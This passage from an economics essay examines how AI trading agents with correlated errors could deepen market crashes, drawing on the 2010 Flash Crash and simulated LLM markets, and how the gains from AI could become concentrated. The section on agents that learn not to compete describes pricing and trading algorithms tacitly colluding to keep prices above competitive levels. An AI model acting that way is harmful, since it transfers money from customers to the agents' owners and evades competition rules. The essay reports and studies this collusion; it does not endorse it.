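Fast obsolescence could also discourage people from building things that take years to pay off. When an asset's income halves every 3.2 months, a buyer who pays more than four and a half months of its starting income will lose money. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* raises a similar problem for customers, who may wonder why they should adopt a service now if a better and cheaper one will arrive within months. A firm that can get a job done today for $100, or in three months for $53, should wait only if the delay costs it less than $47. The rapid growth in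 use suggests that few firms think it is worth waiting.

The chip market has so far moved towards longer commitments. Start-ups could once reserve computing power for a year, but TecnoAndroid reports that suppliers increasingly ask them to commit for three years and pay 30% to 40% in advance. SpaceX, however, prefers to rent out its chips on short contracts because it has been able to renew them at higher prices, according to Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore*. Scarcity currently seems to affect the length of these contracts more than the speed of technical progress does.

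Hanson predicts that capital will become less durable as growth speeds up. In the em economy, builders would quickly assemble shorter-lived buildings from modular units, and single-use products would become more attractive. High interest rates are enough to explain this. If one building lasts fifty years and another lasts five, and both bring in the same yearly rent, the durable one is worth about four times as much at an interest rate of 5%. At 100%, it is worth less than 1% more, so hardly anyone would pay extra for durability.

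This would happen even if nothing went out of date, and Hanson expects innovation to matter less to ems than it does to people now. Property could therefore be perfectly secure even in a world where buildings are flimsy.

Old chips are valuable because the industry can't yet build chips and power supplies fast enough, so CoreWeave's contract to rent out A100s until 2029 doesn't necessarily contradict Hanson's prediction. If chip factories could ever duplicate themselves within weeks, as factories do in the em economy, customers would have much less reason to rent old chips, and their value would probably fall quickly.

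## Whether identical, fast-acting agents make crashes worse

A crash can destroy an asset's value in minutes, while obsolescence usually takes months or years. Crashes might become more common if most traders ran on a few AI models, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistake at the same time. But crashes might become rarer if the models value assets more accurately than people do.

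### Why the mistakes of copies don't cancel out

Suppose 10,000 traders each estimate the value of a share that is really worth $100, and each is typically wrong by $10. If their errors are independent, the high and low guesses mostly cancel out, and the average guess is wrong by about 10 cents. But if all the traders run the same model on the same news, they may all guess $10 too low, and then the average is also $10 too low.

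Most cases lie somewhere in between. Let s² be the variance of each trader's error, so that s is its typical size, and let rho be the correlation between any two traders' errors (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). The sum of n errors has a variance made up of n terms of s² and n(n − 1) terms of rho·s². Dividing by n² gives

variance of the average error = s²(rho + (1 − rho)/n).

Adding traders shrinks (1 − rho)/n but does not change rho. With 10,000 traders and a rho of 0.2, the average guess is typically wrong by $4.47, about 45 times the error that independent traders would make. The crowd is no more accurate than five independent traders. A correlation of 0.2 is what 10,000 agents would have if they were exact copies of five unrelated models.

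Real models are correlated. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were worth about 1.4 independent ones. By the formula, that implies a correlation of about 0.68, at which even a million forecasters would be worth fewer than 1.5 independent ones.

Human errors are correlated too, or there would be no bubbles. In a large market, the average error is roughly s√rho, where s is the typical size of an individual error and rho is the correlation between errors. If AI agents' individual errors were half the size of people's, those errors could be four times as correlated before the average error exceeded people's.

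### The Flash Crash of 2010

The best-known crash to involve fast automated trading happened on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when American share prices were already falling over worries about European debt. The SEC and the CFTC, which regulate American shares and futures, reconstructed it in a joint report that September. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that sold at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

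High-frequency traders, whose programs often hold an asset for only seconds, bought many of the contracts. They didn't want to keep so many and soon began selling them, largely to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The fund's program reacted to the extra volume by selling faster.

The futures fell by about 5% in 13 minutes and pulled share prices down. At its lowest point the Dow Jones index was about 9% below the previous day's close. Some shares sold for a cent because the only remaining offers to buy were ones traders had never expected anyone to accept. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and by about 3 o'clock most prices had recovered. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

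The regulators blamed the fund's sale and the automatic responses to it. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2017 paper by Kirilenko and colleagues, who found that automated market makers couldn't absorb the selling because they could bear less risk than traditional ones. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but didn't start it. The programs involved were much simpler than today's AI models and weren't copies of one another, but the crash still happened because one program ignored the price and many fast traders were all trying to sell what they had just bought.

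American exchanges now pause trading in a share if its price stays at the edge of a band around its recent average. They also stop the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. That happened four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time, though prices kept falling for part of the month. The pauses for single shares caused trouble on 24 August 2015, when there were nearly 1,300, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares, and traders struggled to value those funds. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its market for the day after a 7% fall, and dropped it within a week. Many analysts thought the rule had made investors rush to sell before the market closed.

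### A simulated market of AI traders

Wang and Saxena tested how language models would behave in a crash by giving GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash 108 market situations each, three times over. The model held 300 shares in every situation, and in half of them it read an unsourced headline that the company was under investigation. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they read the headline, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all their shares. Without a headline, Luna never traded, but DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when its shares were already losing money and the price had just fallen 6%.

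Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in a share worth $100. Hundreds of agents, each acting once every four minutes, copied one model's decisions, while other traders bought whenever the price fell below $100. The table shows the average maximum fall in price.

| Shock | No AI agents | 400 Luna agents | 400 Gemini agents | 400 DeepSeek agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake headline | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.5% | 9.6% |
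| Somebody sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes | 2.6% | 2.6% | 4.6% | 6.7% |
| A crash the size of 2010's | 9.2% | 9.2% | 10.8% | 17.3% |

The 400 agents own 120,000 shares between them. Selling that many shares over ten minutes lowers the price by only 2.6%, but after the headline the agents sell within about four minutes, faster than the bargain hunters can buy.

The trading pause that American exchanges use didn't start in any of 300 simulated headline crashes, because it compares the price with a five-minute average, which was also falling. It did start in the 2010-sized crash, where it limited the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents to 12.9%. A stricter rule, which froze the agents' orders after an unusually sharp fall within one minute, reduced the fall in the headline crash from about 9.6% to 1.1%.

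Limits on each agent's losses helped when they stopped the agent from trading. When they triggered an automatic sale of its shares instead, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, because each forced sale pushed other agents past their own limits.

The simulated market is thin. In a real market, selling $12 million of a large company's shares over ten minutes would hardly move the price. In a simulated market five times deeper, Wang and Saxena needed 1,500 agents to cause a crash every time. That is about 1% of the agent-run accounts that the American broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but all 1,500 would have to own the same share and trade on the same model's decisions.

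Some models were also more sceptical of hoaxes that had actually happened. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions about a false 2013 tweet from the Associated Press and a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, usually replying that the news needed confirming. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when the 2013 tweet named Barack Obama, but in 96% when it said "the President" instead. Gemini had apparently recognised the original hoax, so tests based on famous events can make a model look more careful than it is.

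### Bubbles with and without people

Other experiments let models set prices without any outside shock. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared markets of 20 copies of one model with 19 markets of people. Traders could hold cash, which earned 5% a period, or shares, which each paid an average dividend of 0.7 a period, so a share was worth 0.7/0.05 = 14. The average price in the human markets was typically about 21 away from that value. The error was about 5 with GPT-3.5, the worst model, and less than 1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

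In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) tested the same two models in nearly the same market and got much worse results, with typical errors of about 4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5 for GPT-4o. Across their 14 models, the error ranged from almost nothing with DeepSeek V3 to nearly 11 with Llama 3.1, though the newer Llama 3.3 priced the share almost perfectly. An update to a popular model could therefore make a real market much calmer or much more volatile overnight.

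Ouyang and Sui could also shrink the bubbles by telling agents to focus on the share's true value, or enlarge them by telling agents to follow trends. The agents acted on their forecasts much more readily than human investors, who often fail to act on what they believe. That failure can slow a bubble down.

*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in a market where prices depend directly on forecasts. Six agents forecast the price over 50 periods, and each period's price was (their average forecast + 3)/1.05. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also the asset's true value. Groups of people had formed bubbles in five out of six such markets. Five of the models formed bubbles, three stayed at or near 60, and seven did neither.

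A market of six different models produced a bubble in 26 of 50 runs, although only two of the six models produced bubbles when trading with copies of themselves. The error that the six models shared made up 41% of their average squared error. If their errors had been unrelated, that share would have been about 17%.

More capable models didn't reliably correct the others. When Gemini 3 Flash traded with five bubble-forming copies of Qwen3-14B, it began by forecasting the true value, then switched to predicting what the others would forecast. It earned 536 a period, against 388 for the Qwen agents, and made the price swings larger. GPT-5 Mini also began to follow the trend, but it earned less and made the swings smaller. Correcting a bubble may be less profitable than joining it, even for an agent that can forecast the asset's true value.

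### Herding is different from thinking alike

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, found that AI agents copy one another less than people do. They used four AI models to repeat an experiment in which 32 finance professionals each received a private hint about an asset's value and could see how earlier participants had traded. The professionals traded on their own hint 46–51% of the time, and the models did so 61–97% of the time. The professionals disregarded their hint and relied on the trading history in about 20% of their decisions, compared with 0–9% for the models.

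This is good evidence against herding in the strict sense, but agents can make correlated errors without copying each other. Each agent in the experiment had its own hint, whereas thousands of real agents may read the same headline and could all sell at once, even if each ignores what the others do. Hansen and Lee also found that the models shared a quirk of making very few rational decisions when red stood for good news and green for bad, presumably because they had learned the colours' usual meanings from human writing.

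### Agents that learn not to compete

Agents can also act alike by colluding. Suppose two shops charge $10 for something that would cost $6 if they competed. If one shop's program cuts its price to $9 and the other's quickly matches it, the first program learns that cutting prices doesn't raise profits. Both can then stay at $10 without communicating. Hadfield and Koh describe experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level.

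Hadfield and Koh also cite evidence from German petrol stations, where pricing software spread from 2017. Assad and colleagues found that in areas with two or three stations, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software. A simpler explanation for some collusion is that the programs haven't experimented enough to discover that a price cut would raise profits. Abada and Lambin, whom Hadfield and Koh also cite, found that forcing the programs to experiment more brought prices closer to the competitive level.

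Dou, Goldstein and Ji found similar collusion in simulated financial markets. After a few unlucky losses, trading algorithms learned to avoid aggressive trades, and they all earned more as a result. This kind of collusion moves money from customers to the agents' owners, and it can happen even while prices stay stable.

### The Bank of England's warnings

On 26 November 2026, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that the borrowing that pays for AI was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". For example, a chipmaker might invest in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. If the AI company failed, the chipmaker would lose both its investment and a customer. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the Bank's estimate that the largest cloud companies' AI-related bond issues would more than double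 in 2026, to over $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

Major share indices had fallen by about 4–6% in three months, partly because of doubts about AI companies' prospects, but other markets were little affected, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. In July the Bank of England had considered a sharper fall and thought it could cut British GDP by up to 2.2 percentage points (LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026)).

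The Bank also wrote that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and in groups. Two weeks earlier Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had warned that trading agents might collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). But this danger lies mostly in the future. In a speech that June, Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden said that financial firms used autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk work such as research (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*).

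Instability from financing AI and instability from AI agents have different causes. Disappointing profits could make AI companies' shares collapse even if every trader were human. Agents could also crash the wheat market without anyone having borrowed to build a data centre. The flash crash reversed within the hour because nothing had happened to the companies whose shares fell, but if a company can't repay its bonds, a pause in trading won't change that.

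Similar agents could still deepen a fall that began with bad debts. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) quotes the Bank of England's concern about "correlated momentum-driven positions", meaning that many investors have bought because prices were rising and may sell together when prices fall. DeepSeek's agents sold in much the same way in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

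### What could make crashes milder

A crash ends when enough traders see that prices are too low and buy, and AI agents could spot low prices and buy sooner than people. In Wang and Saxena's market, doubling the bargain hunters' demand halved the 2010-sized crash, from 9.2% to 4.6% without agents and from 17.3% to 8.6% with 400 DeepSeek agents. But speed helps only if the fast agents buy. When the DeepSeek agents acted every minute instead of every four minutes, they sold into the fall sooner and deepened it to 35.9%.

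Better forecasts would help even if all the agents were identical, because agents that make the same correct forecast do no harm. In *Machine Spirits*, six copies of Gemini 3 Flash forecast exactly 60, the asset's correct value, in every period. However, they could calculate that value by dividing the dividend by the interest rate, and a real company's value is harder to work out.

Regulators could also limit how much trading runs on any one model. By the formula, replacing one model with ten unrelated ones would cut the average error by about two thirds. If the ten had a correlation of 0.5, the error would fall by only a quarter. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a mixture of three models reduced the 2010-sized crash from 17.3% to 12.8%. With 400 agents, however, the fake headline still crashed the market every time, because all three models sold on it. Variety may become harder to maintain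 as models improve. Wang and Saxena cite work by Ross and colleagues in which more capable models behaved more alike.

Varying when the agents acted did more to prevent headline crashes. When each agent had its own interval of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in 13% of runs, though 600 still did so in 97%.

Some exchanges already delay orders by a fraction of a second, and the economist Eric Budish and colleagues have proposed executing orders in batches, for example ten times a second. Such short delays remove the reward for being slightly faster than everyone else, but they would do little about agents that all sell during the same four minutes. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a separate currency for AI agents, which could slow the spread of a crisis if regulators controlled its exchange for ordinary money.

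Longer pauses interrupt normal trading. The rule that froze orders after a sharp one-minute fall also stopped trading among 400 Gemini agents about 2.4 times an hour when there was no shock. Loosening the rule reduced these false alarms to 1.5 an hour, and the looser rule combined with the loss limits still prevented most of the damage.

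## What would concentrate the gains, and what would spread them

Even if AI-run markets never crashed, a few owners could end up with nearly everything. Concentration can happen among firms, owners or AIs, and each kind can occur without the others. For example, one company could supply most of the world's AI while fifty million pensioners owned equal shares in it. One family could own a thousand small companies that compete with each other. Copies of one AI model could do most of the work for firms and owners of every kind, and might also come to own most property if the law allowed it. A competition authority could break up the giant company, but this wouldn't reduce the family's wealth.

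### Costs that fall as a firm grows

Training an AI model is expensive, but using it for one more task costs very little. If a developer spends $10 billion on training and $1 on running each task, its average cost is $11 per task for a billion tasks, but only $2 for ten billion. The larger developer can charge $3 per task and make a profit, while the smaller one would lose $8 per task at that price.

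A growing market weakens this advantage. If both firms sold ten times as many tasks, their costs per task would be $2 and $1.10, and the smaller firm might survive by being slightly better at something. The advantage lasts only if the leaders keep spending more on training as the market grows, which they have done so far.

A firm's AI agents could also improve by learning from their own work. Hadfield and Koh describe a loop in which finished jobs become training data, better agents win more jobs, and those jobs supply more data. Companies already use customer data to predict demand, but extra data soon adds little. Hadfield and Koh think agents could keep improving with far more data than a person could absorb, and the firm could copy each improvement to all its agents. No such loop has yet kept one developer ahead for long. The leader on Epoch AI's index has changed within months.

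Human firms stop growing partly because managers can't pass on everything they know or watch everyone who might shirk. AI agents can share information almost instantly, and developers can try to train them not to shirk. A firm that ran on them could manage more industries at once.

Chen, Elliott and Koh model this kind of expansion in *Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age*. Each firm has some scarce capabilities, which make it competitive in certain markets. It can merge with another firm, split in two or acquire capabilities that nobody is using. The paper derives upper and lower limits on the size of the largest firm when none of these moves would be profitable. Both limits rise abruptly as the same capabilities become valuable in more markets.

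A random network is a simpler model of how such a jump can happen. In a network of a thousand industries, a line joins any two that need the same skill, and the lines fall at random. With an average of 0.5 lines per industry, the industries form only small clusters. With an average of 1.5, about 58% of them belong to one connected cluster, and with an average of two, about 80% do. A firm that expanded along the lines would soon run out of new industries in the sparse network, but could reach most of the economy in the denser ones. It might still face competition there from other large firms doing the same.

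### Personal agents that are hard to leave

Customers can switch between AI models fairly easily. Von Thun argues in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* that personal agents will be harder to leave, because they learn a user's preferences and work through the user's bank, calendar and email accounts.

Suppose teaching a new agent what the old one knew would take 20 hours, and the user values an hour at $25. The old agent's provider could overcharge by up to $500 in total before the user gained by leaving. At an interest rate of 5%, that equals $25 a year forever, or $2.5 billion a year from 100 million users. If the user could move the agent's memory across in one hour, the limit would fall to $1.25 a year per user. In *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated*, FitzGerald wants users to have a right to export their agents' memories, chat histories and files in standard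 formats. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers with a model of their choice.

The largest technology companies also have an advantage in attracting new users because they can bundle agents with their existing products. Google does this with Search and Android, Meta with WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft with Office. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) predicts that platform-controlled agents will further entrench the platforms. It calls for wide public access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns. Von Thun accepts that the market for agents is still competitive.

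The big platforms are also blocking one another's agents. Amazon won't let Meta's agent, Muse, into its shop. It cites security and privacy, but Mint's *Amazon doesn’t want Meta’s AI agent to shop on its site* points out that agents don't look at advertisements and that Amazon would rather people used its own shopping bot. Delta Air Lines has stopped agents from booking flights, and JPMorgan Chase, Citi and Bank of America are keeping outside agents out of customers' accounts, according to The Journal's *Could an AI agent work for you*. But Meta has made deals with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy. No single agent can take over shopping while the biggest shops refuse to deal with it, so these barriers protect several incumbents and make one new monopoly less likely.

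Common technical standards help smaller companies enter the market. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have adopted the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's open standard for connecting AI assistants to outside services, so a small firm can build one connection instead of four. But Business Standard's *How AI agent marketplaces could become the app stores* notes that each assistant has a directory of approved services, and whoever runs the directory decides what customers see.

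European regulators have begun forcing platforms to open up to competitors. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give rival AI services access to 11 Android features that its own services use. *Google and Apple are clashing with the EU* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Google has until July 2027 to open Android and must start sharing search data with competitors in January. Google has appealed.

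The order may make users less secure. *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI* (Bologa, 2026) reports that Google must open six of the features, including access to the microphone, camera and screen, to any outside app without certification. The other five include operating apps through simulated taps and typing. Google can require certification for those, but users can opt out of it, and Google warns that scammers will persuade them to. Google has an interest in raising the alarm, but a hijacker would also want control of an agent that can read the screen and press buttons.

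American law is further behind. A draft bill that Senator Mark Warner released in June would require platforms with at least 50 million American customers to admit independent agents that users had authorised. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) traces the idea to the rules that let people keep their phone numbers when they change companies. The bill would also give agents a legal duty to their users, so Amazon's assistant could not favour Amazon at a customer's expense.

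### A simulated job market for AIs

The best-rated plumber in a town can visit only a few houses a day, so other plumbers get work too. An AI agent can take every job it wins if it has enough chips. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) studied the effect of this difference using AI-Work, a simulated marketplace for freelance jobs.

In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve a skill. Simulated clients choose by price and by the agent's public rating for that kind of work, with some random variation. Good work raises the rating, which helps the agent win more jobs.

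Chiu and colleagues first filled the market with 100 agents that acted at random. When agents could do many jobs at once, those with the best ratings took a disproportionate share. With one type of job, a single agent could dominate, and the Gini coefficient for the division of work was 0.70. With 64 types of job and a separate rating for each, agents found their own niches and the coefficient fell to 0.24. Variety in the work can therefore offset much of the advantage of doing many jobs at once, unless one model is the best at everything.

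Eight language models then competed against two simple programs. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, came first with 15% of the market, just ahead of GPT-5 with 14%. It did so by bidding low, with winning bids that averaged 55% of the client's budget. The weakest model, Llama 4 Maverick, got under 4%. This contest could hardly have produced a runaway winner, because each agent could do at most three of the 16 jobs listed in a round, or 19%.

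An agent's reasoning also affected its success. Chiu and colleagues told some copies of GPT-5 to assess their own skills, study their rivals and plan ahead. Those copies won about 1.5 times the market share of copies with ordinary prompts. A small advantage in strategy could matter a great deal in a market where agents can take unlimited work.

Chiu and colleagues warn against reading their results as numerical forecasts. In the main experiments, a formula turned each agent's skill into a quality score, so the agents did no actual work. The simulation also leaves out collusion, disputes over quality and the cost of computing. Leaving out computing costs matters most for concentration, because an agent with a thousand jobs needs roughly a thousand times as much computing as an agent with one, and the owners of the chips might keep most of the earnings.

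### When capital no longer needs workers

Trammell and Patel's forecast is about the owners of capital, and it would hold even if thousands of firms competed. It starts from the reason why large fortunes have not already grown to take up the whole economy. Suppose that capital worth 100 earns 10% a year, so its owners receive 10 while workers receive 20. The owners save until they have 200, but the return drops to 4% because there are too few workers to use the new machines well. The extra saving has therefore reduced the owners' income as a group to 8 and raised wages to, say, 28.

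If machines can run themselves, the return might stay at 10%. Doubling the capital then doubles the owners' income to 20 and leaves wages at 20. After ten doublings, the owners receive 10,240 and the workers still receive 20, so capital's share of income has risen from a third to 99.8%. The workers earn as much as before, but a person's income now depends almost entirely on what they own.

Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone held the same mix of assets, full automation would raise the income figure to about 0.75. But poorer people mostly own assets that would gain less. About half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans is in property, mainly their homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to an automated economy. Company shares would gain much more, and their ownership has a Gini coefficient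 well above 0.9. The richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares, and the poorest half own 1%.

Differences in saving would then widen the gap. Take two families that each start with $1 million and earn 20% a year. If one saves 90% of its income and the other saves half, their fortunes grow by 18% and 10% a year. After fifty years the first family is 33 times as rich as the second. Today a poor family can catch up through a child who earns a high salary or starts a company. It could no longer do so once AIs do those jobs too and belong to whoever already has capital. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to combine cheap labour with imported machines.

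All of this requires secure property. If each rich family had a 10% chance every year of losing everything, only about five in a thousand would still have their original fortune after fifty years. Trammell and Patel's forecast therefore conflicts with forecasts that property will be seized generally, because today's shareholders can't end up owning everything if their shares are taken. The economy could still be winner-take-all if a government or an AI seized their fortunes, but the new owner would need secure property from then on.

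### Investments that only the rich can buy

Trammell and Patel also argue that large investors earn more because they can buy into private companies early. When they wrote, the Sultan of Oman could buy into xAI, but an American saving for retirement could not do so directly. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in 2025. They expect the rise to continue, because outsiders struggle to judge a company whose main asset is secret technology. In a very unequal world, companies would also have less reason to seek money from the public.

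That example is out of date. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, listed its shares in June 2026, and Anthropic followed on 19 November in the largest listing ever. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $107 billion, including private sales, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the company set aside up to 20% of the offering for individuals, compared with the usual 5% to 10%. AI developers need so much money that they still have reason to raise it from the public.

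But most of the growth had already happened. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) values the company at $183 billion in September 2025 and about $350 billion two months later. Its value therefore rose about eightfold in the 14 months before the public could buy shares, though early investors gained somewhat less because the company kept issuing new ones. By the close of the first day, people who got shares at the offer price of $83 were up 17%, while those who bought at the opening price of $111.50 were down 13%.

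Investors who buy shares before a public listing can still lose money. Kiplinger's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that, according to the head of one investment firm, sellers offered the firm Anthropic shares that summer at private valuations well above $2 trillion. Anyone who accepted had a paper loss of at least a quarter at the listing valuation. A public listing also does nothing for people who own no shares, who made up 42% of Americans in 2022.

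### Three replies to Trammell and Patel

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) doubts that wages would shrink to almost nothing as a share of income. For that to happen, capital would have to keep growing without limit, unless machines could replace workers perfectly in every task. But people add machines only while the return is high enough. If AI equipment loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a further 3%, a new machine must earn at least 33% a year, however many there already are. If a shortage of land, energy or anything else eventually pushes the return below that, capital stops growing. Capital's share of income might then settle at 70% or 80%.

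The objection weakens the most extreme version of the forecast, but income would still be very unequal if capital received 80% of it. With a Gini coefficient of 0.9 for capital income and 0.4 for wages, the overall coefficient could be as high as 0.80, well above South Africa's record of 0.63.

Albrecht also disputes Trammell and Patel's remedy, a high, progressive global tax on capital. If savers insist on 5% after tax, a 50% tax means machines must earn 10% before tax. Firms then build fewer machines, and workers with fewer machines earn less. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth. Their example shows how easily owners could avoid a national tax. At an interest rate of 100%, an investor with equal capital in two countries could have twice as much in the low-tax one within a year, just by putting all new investment there. Albrecht's worry about wages applies mainly to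 the transition, because once wages are negligible, a tax can't lower them much.

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson questions whether inequality would matter, arguing that if robots can do everything, everyone can have everything, no matter who owns the robots. He also expects people to keep paying for human company, art and conversation. Farming employed 81% of Americans in 1810 and about 1% two centuries later, and the people who left it found better-paid work that nobody had foreseen. If customers insist on human workers, labour stays scarce and the old correction still works. Trammell and Patel assume instead that people would accept a machine-made substitute for nearly everything.

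Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Dos Capital* that cheap goods don't help someone with no income. A very small tax could support everyone in a world made rich by AI, but somebody would have to be willing and able to collect it. Mowshowitz would happily accept a thousand times today's wealth while other people owned galaxies. He cares less about unequal fortunes than about the political power they buy.

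Thompson and Mowshowitz both think the weakest part of the forecast is its implausible assumption that AI could become so capable while humans still controlled it under the property laws of 2025. Mowshowitz says the conclusion follows easily if humans keep owning the capital and their claims remain valid at any scale, but he disputes those assumptions.

Even if everyone respected human property, humans might not keep most of the wealth if AIs could own things too. Suppose AIs start with 1% of all wealth and save 95% of their income, while humans save half. If both earn a 20% annual return, the AIs own more than the humans after about 58 years. At 100% a year, it takes about 18. This happens without any AI stealing or breaking a contract, and the humans get richer throughout. Trammell and Patel's argument about thrifty families therefore applies even more strongly to AIs, which don't need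 to buy food. Assadi and Barnett recommend giving AIs a legal right to property to make humans safer, but that right would also let the heaviest savers in the economy build up wealth.

### What would spread the gains

The OECD says in a policy brief that the expected benefits of AI depend largely on whether new firms can enter the market and customers can switch cheaply. Free models help with both. The fall in AI prices has already shown that customers can gain a great deal from an industry without owning shares in it.

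An open model limits what the leader can charge even if few people use it. Suppose the best model does a job worth $100 to a customer, and an open model some months behind does it less well, so that the result is worth $80 and the computing costs $5. The customer gains $75 from the open model, so the leader can charge at most $25. If the open model fell so far behind that its result was worth only $20, the leader could charge up to $85. The leader therefore needs a wide lead to charge monopoly prices. Distillation, in which rivals train their models on the best model's answers, keeps the lead narrow.

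The history of railways also gives some reason to doubt that AI developers will keep most of the value they create. Trammell and Patel note that most of the gains from railways went to people who bought and sold goods that had become cheaper to move, not to the railways' owners or engineers. With AI, much of the profit could go to the owners of what every model needs, such as chips, power and land. That would spread the gains beyond a few AI companies but not necessarily beyond a few rich people, who may also own the chip companies.

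### Why easy copying hurts monopolies

The easier an AI model is to copy, the less secure it is as an asset and the harder it is to monopolise. If a developer earns a monopoly profit only until a rival copies its model, the monopoly is worth 1/(r + m) years of profit, where r is the discount rate and m is the yearly rate of copying. With r at 5%, a model that stays exclusive for ten years on average is worth 6.7 years of profit. If rivals copy it after six months on average, it is worth about half a year's profit. Customers gain most of what the developer loses, because they start paying competitive prices nine and a half years sooner on average.

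Only copying has this effect, because a thief who takes money or shares leaves the number of owners unchanged.

| What happens | What the owner loses | Effect on concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Several rivals distil the model | Part of its lead | More sellers and lower prices |
| Somebody posts the weights online | Its exclusive right in practice | Anyone with enough chips can compete |
| One rival secretly steals the weights | Its position as the only seller | At most one more seller |
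| Somebody seizes money or shares | The whole asset | The same fortune with a different owner |

An economy could therefore be insecure for AI developers but fairly equal among firms, or safe for developers but full of monopolies. A monopoly that rested only on a model probably couldn't last if everyone could copy the model. Monopolies in chips or electricity could survive, because they depend on physical equipment that is much harder to copy. When models become common, owners of the scarce equipment can charge more for it.

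Better security would also help monopolists. When a developer checks its customers' identities and closes resellers' accounts, it protects its model from distillation but also shields its prices from competition. Google's restrictions on Android keep out both scammers and rival assistants. Regulators who want both secure agents and competitive markets will sometimes have to choose between them. However, giving users the right to move an agent's memory to another provider seems to weaken monopolies without reducing security much, as long as the current provider verifies who is requesting the transfer.

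Developers can also escape the trade-off by keeping their best models private. Rivals can distil a model only if they can query it, so a developer that fears copying might stop selling access and instead use the model itself to trade shares, design drugs or build the next model. That would end the low prices for customers and remove competitors' easiest way to catch up.

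## When a small lead becomes permanent

A developer that keeps its best model private may stay ahead for longer. How much that is worth depends on how fast the leader is growing. Suppose a follower traces the leader's path exactly but reaches every point a time L later. If output doubles every d, the leader is always 2^(L/d) times as large as the follower. For a lead of six months, that gives:

| Doubling time | Leader's size compared with the follower's |
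|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.02 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

If two countries' economies double every 20 years, hardly anyone would notice that one was six months ahead. In Hanson's em economy, which doubles every month, the same lead would make one city 64 times as large as its neighbour.

Neither the delay nor the ratio grows in this model. The follower keeps getting richer, and if growth ever stops, it catches up completely six months later. Such a lead becomes permanent only if, while it lasts, the leader uses it to buy, blockade or conquer the follower. A country 64 times as large as its rival might do that in six months, but a country 2% larger could not.

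### What narrows a lead

The model leaves out the economic ties that real competitors have. Trade and investment let a follower share in the leader's growth. If the follower's citizens owned 5% of an economy 64 times as large as their own, their income would be about 4.2 times what they earned at home, and the ratio of the leader's income to the follower's would fall from 64 to about 14. That depends on the leader continuing to honour the follower's ownership rights.

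Leaks shorten the lead, L. If spies or departing employees cut a six-month lead to three months, the ratio of leader to follower falls from 64 to 8, assuming monthly doubling.

Competitors also buy from the same suppliers. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that American-designed chips will provide about 65% of the AI computing capacity available to China in 2027. When American customers fund better chips, Chinese developers get some of the benefit. But the lead can widen if a supplier's government forbids it to serve the follower.

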